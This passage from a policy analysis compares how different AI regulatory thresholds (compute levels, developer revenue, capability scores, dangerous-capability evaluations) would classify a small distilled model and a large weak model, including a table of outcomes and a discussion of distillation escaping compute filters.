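- A badly trained dense model has 500 billion parameters. Training it on 40 trillion tokens took 6 × (500×10^9) × (40×10^12) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP, but it scores only 130 and fails at the attack. Its developer earns $2 billion a year from AI.

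| Design | Small, capable student | Large, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Not covered | Covered |
| EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Covered unless its provider successfully contests this |
| Falling with efficiency (now 3.3×10^24 FLOP) | Not covered for about four more months | Covered |
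| A tenth of the largest run, if that run took 10^27 FLOP | Not covered | Covered, just |
| Developer with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Not covered | Covered |
| Capability index of at least 145 | Covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Covered, if the tester tries hard enough | Not covered |
| Filter at 10^25 FLOP, then evaluation | Never evaluated | Evaluated, then released from further duties |
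| Filter at 10^24 FLOP, then evaluation | Evaluated and covered | Evaluated, then released from further duties |

Most pairs of models fit a compute threshold better than this one. By the earlier estimate, a model with ten times the compute of another from the same date has about an 84% chance of scoring higher, and these two differ 50-fold. Still, for this pair, lowering a fixed threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 doesn't change whether either model is covered, and adding a size test for the developer creates a second way for the student to fall outside the rule.

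The filter at 10^24 classifies both models correctly, but it would require evaluations of many more models, some of them from small companies. That revives part of Sacks's objection, though a screening test costs far less than the full set of duties. The filter could still miss a company that distills a frontier model into somebody else's open-weight model. If the law counts only the company's own fine-tuning, the total might be 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP. No practical compute filter is that low, so finding such a model would depend on disclosure of its teacher, a user's report, or testing by a regulator who didn't wait for a compute figure.
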